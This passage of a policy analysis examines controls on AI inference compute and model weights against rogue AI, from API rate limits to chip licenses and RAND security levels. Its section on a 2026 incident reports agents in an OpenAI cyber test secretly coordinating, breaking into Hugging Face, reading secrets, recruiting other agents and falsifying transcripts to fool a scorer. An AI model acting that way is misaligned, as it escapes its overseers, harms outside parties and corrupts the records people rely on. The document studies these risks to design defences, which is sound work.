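Most API controls depend on metering. Metering does not stop any use by itself, but a provider needs it to enforce any limit. Ansari studied the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon in May 2026 and found that all four count the tokens read and written for every request, with a separate count for tokens used for reasoning.

A rate limit caps the requests or tokens an account can use per minute. Anthropic's lowest tier allowed 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute, and its highest allowed 4,000 requests and up to 10 million input tokens. If an agent reads 100 tokens per second, as in the estimate for Mistral Large 4, and sends a request every ten seconds, the lowest tier could support five agents and the highest about 670. An operation with 5,000 agents would need 1,000 accounts in the lowest tier or eight in the highest. Agents that resend a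 long history with each request would reach the limits sooner.

Moving up to a tier with higher rate limits can be cheap, since OpenAI's highest tier required only $1,000 in payments. For rate limits to be useful against rogue agents, a provider would also have to verify customers before raising their limits.

Spending caps mainly protect honest customers from theft. At Mistral's API prices, running an agent continuously costs about $475 a month, so a monthly cap of $500 would limit a thief with a stolen key to one such agent. METR could not set such a cap on the key it lost. A rogue customer would set the cap as high as it could afford, so the provider would have to impose a low default on new accounts.

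To find an operation that uses several accounts, a provider can compare payment details, network addresses and hours of activity. It can also compare the text of the requests, which a company that only rents out GPUs normally can't see, and agents working for the same model may well receive similar instructions. But OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and Google keeps its for 90, and OpenAI has agreed with some customers to keep nothing. A slow investigation could therefore miss the earliest evidence.

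Providers can also restrict what an agent does with a model's answers. They can require approval for certain actions or run the agent's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to other systems. These controls work only if the provider runs the tools. When the agent's software runs on the customer's machine, the model returns a command as text and the customer's software carries it out. Ansari found that only OpenAI offered a full sandbox of its own, while the other three mostly left sandboxing to their customers.

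As a last resort, a provider can suspend access. Anthropic's usage policy describes steps ranging from slowing an account down to terminating it, and every provider can also withdraw a model.

| Control | A rogue agent is the customer | The model itself is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Metering | Shows heavy use, which many lawful customers also have | Shows nothing unusual |
| Rate limits | Limit the number of agents per account | Slow harmful and lawful use equally |
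| Spending caps | Limit what a stolen key can buy | Little effect |
| Linking accounts | Exposes an operation split across accounts | No effect, because the customers are unrelated |
| Limits on actions | Work only if the provider runs the tools | Probably the most useful control, if software outside the model enforces it |
| Suspension | Ends access through the accounts already found | Requires withdrawing the model from everyone |

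If the model is misaligned, its training to refuse harmful requests may not be reliable. Ansari distinguishes safeguards in the weights from those in the surrounding software and those on the provider's platform, because someone who fine-tunes a model can remove the safeguards in its weights but can't remove a separate filter or stop the provider from suspending an account. The distinction is also useful when training has gone wrong by accident. However, a model that is good at hacking may attack the surrounding software too.

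### How ready the controls are

Ansari's taxonomy covers twenty mechanisms for governing inference. Six monitor what a system is doing, seven verify that the resulting evidence is true, and seven enforce limits. He rates fifteen as deployable now, two as needing two or three years of integration work, two as needing perhaps five to ten years of research, and one as speculative.

"Deployable" means that a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially, not that a regulator could rely on it. For example, reports of a model's test results count as deployable even though no provider in the study cryptographically signs them, so readers have to trust the company that wrote them.

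Ansari rated all twenty mechanisms, and a second person independently rated seven of them, chosen at random. They agreed on five, and the second rater was one step more cautious on the other two. Ansari rates both of those as deployable, so adopting the second rater's view would reduce the number of deployable mechanisms from fifteen to thirteen. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.53, or 0.74 when weighted to penalize large differences more than small ones. Seven mechanisms are too few to show much about how reliable the ratings are.

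His analysis of adversaries is more relevant to a rogue model. He assesses how well each mechanism works against a hostile developer, deployer (whoever operates the model), user or fine-tuner, each at three levels of capability. Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms are adequate against a low-capability user, six against a medium-capability user and three against a high-capability user.

None of these controls is adequate against a highly capable deployer such as a state, because a state can run the model in its own data centers, where the provider's meters, filters and quotas do not apply. Ansari considers rate limits partly adequate even against such a deployer, arguing that it would still need commercial platforms to reach a large scale. That is doubtful for a state with enough hardware.

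His analysis has no category for a rogue model. A rogue model that buys API access is most like a hostile user, so the number of adequate controls should fall as models improve. One that runs on its own GPUs is most like the hostile deployer. Such a model has far less money than a state, but most of the controls fail against a hostile deployer because the deployer hosts the model itself.

Ansari also compares the twenty mechanisms with controls on hardware. Nine of them have a counterpart that does much the same job. Counting tokens is similar to examining a cloud customer's bills, for example, and suspending an account is similar to an off-switch in a chip. His "conditional substitution principle" is that a regulator gets comparable coverage from applying such a control only to training or only to inference, under two conditions:

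- Most of the activity that the regulator cares about happens at the stage where the control applies.
- There is a limit to how far developers can replace training compute with inference compute, or the reverse.

If either condition fails, Ansari expects three mechanisms that rely on hardware evidence, such as proof of where a request ran, to become more important. The first condition fails for training controls once a rogue model exists, so a complete record of training runs can't replace a record of what is running now. Ansari's argument for the principle is conceptual and does not measure how much either kind of control covers.

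Ansari's readiness ratings cover only large commercial providers. Someone who runs a model on their own machine sends no requests to an API, so a provider has no account to suspend or quota to lower. Networks that split inference across many people's computers are slightly easier to supervise, because the network can be monitored. For a model that runs entirely on local machines, he relies instead on controls built into the hardware.

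### An attack from inside OpenAI's test environment

The largest supply of inference compute that a new model can reach is usually on its developer's own servers. The model already runs there, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the version customers use.

This was the situation when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. OpenAI ran two models in its own research environment, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never intended to release.

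*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through Artifactory, a server from which they could download software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, but their reasoning still took place on machines that OpenAI controlled.

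OpenAI had several chances to stop them earlier:

- Around May 26: An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- June 27: A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. On-call staff traced this to ExploitGym and advised that the run did not have to stop.
- July 5: After Artifactory failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it.
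- July 7: OpenAI resumed its cyber tests. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on July 8.
- July 11 to 13: Agents broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on July 16.
- July 19: Another alert arrived at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37.

The agents were therefore active for more than eight days after they first extracted data from a Hugging Face server, and for 22 days after the June alert. Even on July 19, OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping them. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's systems.

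The amount of compute used would not have revealed the attack. If each eight-GPU machine served 100 agents, as in the Mistral Large 4 example, the 700 attacking agents needed only 56 GPUs. They reasoned for unusually long periods, so they may have needed several times more, but that is still very little for a company of OpenAI's size. Unusual network and account activity triggered the alerts.

No rule discussed so far limited how many agents OpenAI could run, or required anyone to be able to stop them. Checks on GPU customers would have found a well-known company using its own account. The EU's continuing duties on risk and cybersecurity probably applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, but it is less clear whether they applied to the research model. The EU and California may have required a report after the incident if it met their legal definitions.

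A rule that applied only to developers would not cover outside testers. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent created several fake identities and tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. The institute noticed when the agent used Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

### Negligence or a rogue model

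In the same article, the writer Glyn Moody calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues. The argument that the Hugging Face attack was negligence starts from the fact that OpenAI switched off safeguards, set some tasks that may have been impossible, gave the agents shared access to a vulnerable server and resumed testing two days after finding that they had taken that server over. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also points to gaps in monitoring and governance. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said the models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the evaluation.

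Negligence explains why nobody stopped the agents, but not why so many joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack took part. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognized the activity as unethical and outside their task. Many also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, apparently to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a "major warning shot". OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

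OpenAI could stop the tests once it decided to, so the models were not yet rogue in the sense used here. Negligence better describes the three weeks after the June alert. It was less clear by July 19 whether the models were rogue, when agents had administrator control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure.

The choice of word affects the remedy. If the cause was carelessness alone, fines and a legal duty to act on alerts might be enough. If similar models would attack even a careful company, that company also needs controls that work when its own agents try to defeat them.

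### Controls inside the developer

In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) warned that internal agents might use compute meant for experiments to look for ways around monitoring or to copy themselves to new machines. They argued that by the time agents do most of a company's research, the company should have tools to detect agents that misuse large amounts of compute, including inference compute. Their recommendations came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants.

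A good start would be an inventory of inference jobs that lists each job's exact model version, the person responsible, the purpose, the machines, the permitted network connections and an end date. Staff or software would then compare the inventory with what each machine is doing, because comparing only totals could miss many agents. If a developer has 500,000 GPUs and its records are accurate to 1 percent, it could overlook 5,000 GPUs, enough for 62,500 agents. Clymer and colleagues also warn that agents could compromise the servers themselves, so some of the evidence should come from power meters or network equipment that the agents can't reach.

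OpenAI's cleanup shows why the list has to be complete. By July 23, staff had reported that every job using the research model's family was shut down, but on July 29 they found and stopped another version still running with little traffic. However, a complete list would not have revealed the attack itself, because every agent involved belonged to an approved test.

Compute budgets address that problem better. A budget limits the tokens or running time an agent may use, and the agent must not be able to raise the limit itself. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they were allowed to reason for longer. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and those made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. Ending hopeless attempts early would probably have kept many agents from joining.

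But limits on individual agents don't fully limit a group. Wijk and colleagues describe recruiters that looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run risky experiments for the others. Some agents also set up automatic messages to send information to the board after their runs ended. A developer therefore needs a budget for the whole test as well as for each agent. End dates may help even if nobody notices a problem. By the morning of July 12, the runs of all the main coordinators that the investigators identified had ended, which contributed to a sharp drop in the attack.

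The authority to stop a job should belong to someone who doesn't depend on its results. A research team loses time whenever it pauses a test, so it has a reason to dismiss an alert. A separate safety officer could stop any job without the team's consent, and the team would need the officer's approval to restart it.

OpenAI has since adopted part of this approach. Its most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on automatic termination when nobody responds. It says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI made this estimate after studying the attack in detail, and an alert that did reach staff on June 27 did not lead to a stop. The system for stopping jobs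 also has to be separate from the systems the agents use. The secrets that agents read on July 19 included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool.

Outsiders need access to these records because a company may not want to publish its own mistakes. After the attack, two staff members from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand complete transcripts. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in cases they note. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, published before the attack, covers the risks of advanced AI more generally.

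The investigation focused mostly on July 7 to 13 and did not cover OpenAI's own investigation process or planned fixes. It therefore could not establish why staff had let the tests continue in June, which is central to the charge of negligence. METR has since called for investigations that trace such behavior to its causes and check whether the developer's fixes would work. Such investigations could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

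While a test is running, a regulator or auditor with permanent access could see the inventory, the alerts and each decision to continue or stop. It would also need copies of the logs that neither the developer nor its agents can change. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. An independent record of the commands that actually ran would help settle that disagreement.

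## Writing chip and data-center rules that reach inference

A developer can only control models on its own servers. Rules about chips and data centers could reach further, because they apply to anyone who holds the hardware. However, most proposals for such rules come from people who wanted to stop large training runs, and some proposals deliberately spare inference. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes limits on training clusters that would still allow inference and smaller training jobs. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* recommends slowing the connections between chips to prevent unauthorized training. Sparing inference was sensible while training was the main worry, since most lawful customers need inference.

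### Limits on linking chips

The "fixed set" proposal shows the problem most clearly. It would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of other chips, called a pod, and slowly with everything else. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one version, which grew out of a request for comment from the Bureau of Industry and Security and would limit connections outside the pod to less than 1 gigabyte per second.

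Sending data between pods at only 1 gigabyte per second is a serious obstacle to ordinary training, because the pods work on different examples and have to combine their results after every step. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, a pod might have to send 2 terabytes. This takes 33 minutes at that rate, while a training step normally takes less than one minute.

The limit on communication between pods would barely affect a running model. A pod of 16 H100s can hold a copy of Mistral Large 4, and copies in different pods only need to send each other text. Even if a machine sent out all of its 16,000 tokens per second, at about 4 bytes each, it would use less than a ten-thousandth of the permitted speed. An operation with 5,000 agents could spread its 400 GPUs over dozens of pods with almost no loss of performance. To disrupt the operation, a regulator would have to make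 the pods too small to hold a large model, which would slow down every lawful company that runs one. Even pods of eight H100s could hold the 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4, which needs about 600 gigabytes.

The limit is also becoming less effective against training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls its long-term usefulness "increasingly questionable" because newer methods need much less communication between chips. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one case, the machines synchronized only every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the best ones.

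### What a limit on processing speed missed

A rule can also miss inference by measuring the wrong quantity. In October 2023, the US government revised its limits on chip exports to China in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023). The new limits depended on a chip's total processing performance and its performance per unit of area, but not on its memory, which matters for inference. Nvidia then designed the H20 for Chinese customers to stay just below those limits.

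| Chip | Total processing performance | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 gigabytes | 4.0 terabytes per second |
| H100 | 15,832 | 80 gigabytes | 3.35 terabytes per second |
| H200 | 15,832 | 141 gigabytes | 4.8 terabytes per second |

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's processing speed, but its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read its memory, is 19 percent higher. Bandwidth largely determines how fast a model generates text when it serves only a few requests at once. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* reports that the H20's peak output is 20 percent higher than the H100's, with 25 percent less delay between tokens. The advantage is smaller for agents that process long inputs, because processing input depends more on processing speed.

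Mistral Large 4 needs 1.2 terabytes of memory at 8 bits, which takes 15 H100s or 13 H20s. The 13 H20s together have about an eighth of the processing performance of the 15 H100s, so a regulator who counts only processing performance would see a much smaller installation, although it holds the same model. The November 2026 rule on remote access has the same weakness. Its threshold of 12 million units of processing performance equals about 750 H100s, which could hold 50 copies of the model, or about 5,000 H20s, which could hold nearly 400.

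American policy on these chips has changed repeatedly. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reported that Chinese companies had more than 1.3 million H20s on order and described the chips as optimized for inference. But Tencent had also installed some in a facility that it used to train a large model, so the chip was useful for training too.

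President Trump then agreed in December 2025 to sales of the much faster H200. The rule that followed in January 2026 did count bandwidth. It limits case-by-case approval to chips with a processing performance below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (Federal Register, 2026), and the H200 easily meets both limits. The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports* reported the first license in February, but in July a US official told Congress that a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

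James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August, but that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China. By November 17, Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China, and about 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

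All of these decisions concerned competition with China. Some people even wanted to export inference capacity, and Leicht retraces their argument in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*. A rule against rogue models would need to count memory and bandwidth as well as processing speed, and base its limits on what a running copy needs.

### Controls that would reach a running model

Ansari sorts twenty hardware mechanisms into four levels of readiness. "Currently deployable" means that functional prototypes or products exist. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but lack working prototypes, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. The ratings are his own judgments based on published work, so secret or unpublished projects may be further along.

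The last two columns of the table are rough judgments about a rogue model that rents from an honest provider and one whose accomplice owns the chips.

| Control | Readiness | Model rents from an honest provider | Accomplice owns the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | Speculative on the chip, near-term through limits on data centers | No effect on a copy that fits in a pod | No effect on a copy that fits in a pod |
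| Expiring licenses | Require R&D | No effect while the provider keeps renewing | Stop or slow the chips after the license expires |
| Location checks | Near-term in software | Show only where the provider's building is | Can expose chips that are in the wrong place or don't answer |
| Attestation of the model | Near-term with commercial technology, requires R&D against a hostile owner | Blocks unapproved models | Works only if the chip stops without it |
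| Chip register | Near-term | Leads investigators to the provider | Leads them to the last recorded owner |
| Operator logs | Currently deployable, near-term against deliberate evasion | Give investigators evidence and sometimes a warning | No effect |

A regulator could issue each chip an expiring license, a signed digital permit to run for a fixed period. When the license runs out, the chip slows down or stops unless it has received a new one. The license works the same way for training and inference, so nobody has to tell them apart. In the most detailed design that Ansari describes, thousands of small circuits across the chip each check the license and control one essential part. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes a simpler version, delivered as an update to the chip's firmware, its built-in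 software. Existing chips with certain fairly common security features could support it within a year.

In one scheme from RAND, a chip whose license expires falls to 1 percent of its normal performance. An eight-GPU machine that produced 16,000 tokens per second would then produce 160, about what one agent uses. An operation with 100 agents per machine would lose 99 percent of them, but five agents with a machine each could carry on. Stopping a single copy requires the chip to shut down completely or lose the use of most of its memory.

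The main weakness is that the license covers the chip regardless of who rents it, so an honest provider would renew all its licenses, including those for machines that a rogue model is renting. Licenses are more useful against a front company or a smuggled cluster, but in those cases the owner physically holds the chips and can tamper with them. Ansari lists possible attacks, including altered firmware, reused licenses and physical changes to the chip. He thinks that even a state could not afford to alter thousands of chips one by one. This protects against a large operation, but a single copy of the model needs only 8 to 16 chips.

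Engineers could also build chips that can be slowed gradually. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, point out that earlier proposals guard against unauthorized people, while a rogue model may already be running on an authorized chip with broad access to its software. They therefore put the controls in circuits that no software can reach. In simulations of an older Nvidia chip, delaying access to its cache, a small store of fast memory, cut a model's output speed by up to 80 percent. A machine slowed that much would run about 20 agents instead of 100. Their design needs new chips and a separate way to detect misbehavior.

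### Locating and identifying what is running

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a challenge from a server at a known place. Only a chip with the right secret key can answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometers away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A chip's owner could defeat the check by extracting the chip's key or disconnecting the chip, so failing to answer must have a consequence, such as losing the license. The check also can't detect a rogue model running in a data center that is where it should be.

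Congress is close to requiring some form of chip tracking to stop smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026, in a version that did not require location technology or remote shutdown (ZDNet Korea, *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*). Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic inspections would satisfy that version and that owners could hide evidence before an expected inspection. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to put the act in the annual defense bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*).

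The chip industry's trade group had called tracking "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia staff privately told him they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has since announced that neoclouds outside the United States must install its tracking software, according to Eastland.

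Attestation could show which model a chip is running. An H100 has a secret key from the factory, loads only signed firmware and can send a signed report about its software. A rule could require the report to include a fingerprint of the weights, a short code calculated from the whole file. Data centers would then run only models whose fingerprints are on an approved list. A list of banned models wouldn't work, because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint.

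Ansari reported in April 2026 that the protected mode on current GPUs did not yet support jobs spread over several GPUs, which is how large models run. An approved list would also burden lawful users, since each of the more than 80,000 modified Llama models would need its own entry. Attestation also does not help if the approved model is misaligned. OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so that model would probably have been on the list.

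A chip register would record each advanced chip from manufacture to destruction. Fewer than two dozen plants could make chips of this class in 2023, so new chips would be easy to enroll, but owners would have to report the ones they already have. The register would not show who rents a chip, and it would become unreliable if owners resold chips without reporting the sale. Still, investigators who have identified a suspicious chip would know which owner to contact.

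Data-center operators could do more right away. They already record chip-hours, power use and network traffic, which Heim and colleagues think is enough to estimate what type of job a customer is running and how much compute it uses. These records don't show which model is running, so a rule could require any tenant with 64 or more GPUs to declare its models, the person responsible for them and the outside services they contact. The operator would compare the declaration with its own measurements, keep both for at least a year and refuse tenants who won't declare.

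A rogue model could falsely declare an ordinary commercial use, or stay below 64 GPUs. Extra equipment would help only a little. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, tamper-detecting power meters and network monitors could prove that their readings are genuine, but could not show what a chip was computing. False records are still useful after an incident, because the same false story may appear at several data centers.

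### Why a rule cannot simply exempt inference

Rules that exempt inference would also exempt much of modern training. In reinforcement learning, a developer uses one group of machines to run the model on a set of tasks, often many times each, and scores the attempts. A second group adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. The first group, which does only inference between updates, then loads the new weights and starts again.

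By a rough calculation, running the model takes nearly half of the chip time if the chips reach 15 percent of their peak speed when writing and 40 percent when learning. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and learning from it takes about 6. If the developer also discards half of the attempts before the learning step, the share rises to almost two-thirds.

The two groups of machines can be in different data centers. An operator who hosts only the first would see what looks like an ordinary inference customer, except that new weights arrive every so often. Software that classifies jobs has identified training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work. He also expects training and inference to become harder to tell apart as they converge.

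A rule that bans unlicensed training but allows unlimited inference would let a rogue model do much of its reinforcement learning openly. Restricting only inference would disrupt lawful training. It is simpler to count the chips a customer holds, however the chips are used, and use the type of job only to decide which customers to question first.

### How long the old chips will matter

Any requirement that applies only to new chips leaves out those already in use. At the end of 2025, the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents. With 2.6-fold growth, it would have about 52 million by the end of 2026. The table shows what share of the world's capacity would still be unlicensed if every chip sold from 2027 on needed a license and owners kept all their old chips.

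| Years after the rule starts | Capacity grows 2.6-fold a year | Capacity grows 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 67% |
| 2 | 15% | 44% |
| 4 | 2% | 20% |

If capacity grows fast, the rule would soon cover most of what a million agents would need. It would take much longer to affect a small operation, because the number of old chips matters more to it than their share of total capacity. About 60 percent of the capacity in place at the end of 2026 would be less than a year old, so if chips last five years, most of it would stay in service until 2031. If owners then kept 5 percent of the old capacity running, they would have 2.6 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 160,000 copies of Mistral Large 4. Large clouds may also sell their old chips to smaller firms with weaker checks.

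January 2027 is also far too early for most of these mechanisms. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop controls on the chip and 4 more years for them to spread widely. He puts the total at 6 to 8 years or more, which means 2032 at the earliest. He thinks chip manufacturing could become less concentrated between about 2032 and 2036, which would make it harder to impose the controls on every manufacturer. The experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagreed even more widely about hardware verification between states. Their views ranged from an estimate of two years and tens of millions of dollars to a judgment that it is impossible.

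The number of chips without controls keeps growing. Nvidia's data-center revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, up 110 percent from a year earlier, according to Financial Express. A regulator worried about the next two years should therefore begin with operator logs, a register of new sales, and location software. It should also ask manufacturers which existing chips could take a firmware license, although an accomplice could refuse to install the update.

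### Privacy, failure and abuse

Logs of what tenants run could reveal trade secrets, unpublished research or the work of political opponents. Starting the logging requirement at 64 GPUs would exempt most individuals, and operators could keep the records until a court or an emergency order requires them to hand them over. Attestation can be more private, since the report might show only that a model is on the list. But Ansari considers perfect privacy and perfect verification incompatible.

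Licenses create a different danger, because whoever controls the signing key could stop every chip that depends on it. A thief could use a stolen key this way, and a rogue model could use one to disable the computers defending against it. If licenses lasted one day, even an accidental outage of the licensing service could shut down hospitals and banks by the next morning. Thirty-day licenses that owners renew halfway through would leave at least 15 days for repairs, but a chip whose renewal the regulator refused could keep running for 15 to 30 days. Ma and Forzani call full-chip shutdown a single point of failure, and partly for this reason they prefer a gradual slowdown that targets AI work.

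Governments could also abuse the power to switch off chips. The United States has the most influence over the chip supply, and during an unrelated dispute it could threaten to switch off chips used by a foreign country's hospitals or companies. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist, and he warns that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse a register. One proposal would require a majority of a chosen group of governments to approve a shutdown, but nobody has worked out the details, and a rogue model might move before a vote finished. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says several countries would have to inspect the hardware and software together before they could trust that neither had a backdoor.

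If buyers don't trust the controls, some will look for chips without them. China is already developing its own chips, and Ansari cites a model in which overly strict export rules speed up such efforts. A licensing rule that many countries rejected could therefore lead to more hardware that can run a rogue model without a license.

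## Controlling the weights instead of the compute

To keep a model the size of Mistral Large 4 from running anywhere, compute controls would have to cover every suitable group of 8 to 16 GPUs in the world. But until someone steals or publishes the model, its weights exist only on a few servers owned by the developer or its cloud providers. If the weights never leave those servers, nobody has to search for a copy elsewhere. A terabyte of weights also takes much longer to send than a list of passwords, and the transfer is easier to notice.

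This advantage disappears soon after a leak. Mistral Large 4's 1.1-terabyte file takes about two and a half hours to copy over a connection of 1 gigabit per second. If everyone who has the file sends it to one new person in that time, one copy becomes more than 1,000 in about a day. If investigators have a 90 percent chance of finding and deleting any given copy, they have a 35 percent chance of removing all of ten copies and a 0.003 percent chance of removing all of 100.

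A model can cause harm even if its weights never leave the developer's machines. Perfect weight security would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it would have ensured that OpenAI could end the attack by stopping its own machines.

### Five levels of security

RAND (2024) defined five security levels for weights after interviewing 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Each level describes the attackers a system should be able to stop.

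| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls, logs, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Dedicated machines, software that makes copying hard, approval by several people |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption while the model runs |
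| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

A misaligned model that runs on its developer's servers already has inside access, so it most resembles the insiders at level 3. If it is also very good at hacking, level 3 may not be enough. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) treat such a model as a distinct kind of insider threat in their draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They expect defenses against state hackers to counter much of this threat, but the draft contains no measures designed specifically for misaligned models.

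The easiest improvement is to keep fewer copies. RAND points out that excellent protection for one copy achieves little if another copy is less well protected. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, mentions that researchers at AI companies sometimes still have weights on their laptops, although the speaker expects this to become rarer. Cloud companies also hold copies. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights are no more secure than the companies that host them. This is sound, since an attacker can choose the weakest host, but it doesn't prove that any particular host is weak.

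Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Better software can make it easier to limit access. Researchers testing a model usually need only its answers, so the developer can let hundreds of people send it requests while only a few can copy the weights.

### What the laboratories have reached and promised

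In 2024, RAND considered level 5 not yet achievable. Thiergart and colleagues aim to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security engineers from the leading developers, and they want those developers to be able to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to. Their first draft focuses on buildings, chips and organizations because these take years to prepare. A developer that waited until it had a dangerous model could not prepare them in time.

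Outsiders can't easily tell which level a company has reached because, as *Security* notes, companies don't publish it. Their safety frameworks do show what they promise. Under its original policy, Anthropic promised to add stricter safeguards, including some against weight theft, if a model crossed certain capability thresholds. It also promised to pause development if it couldn't add them in time. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that Anthropic now thinks some of these commitments make sense only if other companies match them.

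Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in effect since July 8. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, version 3 kept the existing protections for the company's models, required security against insiders and included RAND's level 4 in its recommendations to the industry. That recommendation is weaker than a promise by Anthropic to reach level 4 regardless of what competitors do.

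Other developers' 2025 frameworks varied widely. Google DeepMind recommended RAND levels based on a model's capabilities, from level 2 for substantial help with cyberattacks to level 4 for the ability to fully automate AI research. OpenAI said it would halt development of a model in its highest risk class until it had specified adequate security controls. Meta planned to restrict its riskiest models to a small number of experts. xAI said its security could stop theft by a motivated attacker without state backing, roughly RAND's level 3.

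An incident at Anthropic in 2026 shows that people can misuse a model without getting its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the flaw gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic learned of the flaw from an outside tip and contained the problem within 90 minutes. Because nobody took any weights, Anthropic could end the misuse by canceling access.

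### Chips that keep the weights encrypted

Encrypting stored weights is routine, but a chip normally has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, so an attacker who controls the server can read them from memory. Confidential computing prevents this by keeping the weights encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the chip.

Thiergart and colleagues describe a design in which the weights arrive encrypted and only the AI chip can decrypt them. The chip blocks the rest of the server from its memory, runs only software that the developer has signed, and encrypts everything again before the server can read it. Connections between chips also carry only encrypted data. A rogue model running on such chips could produce text, but it couldn't copy its own weights just by controlling the server.

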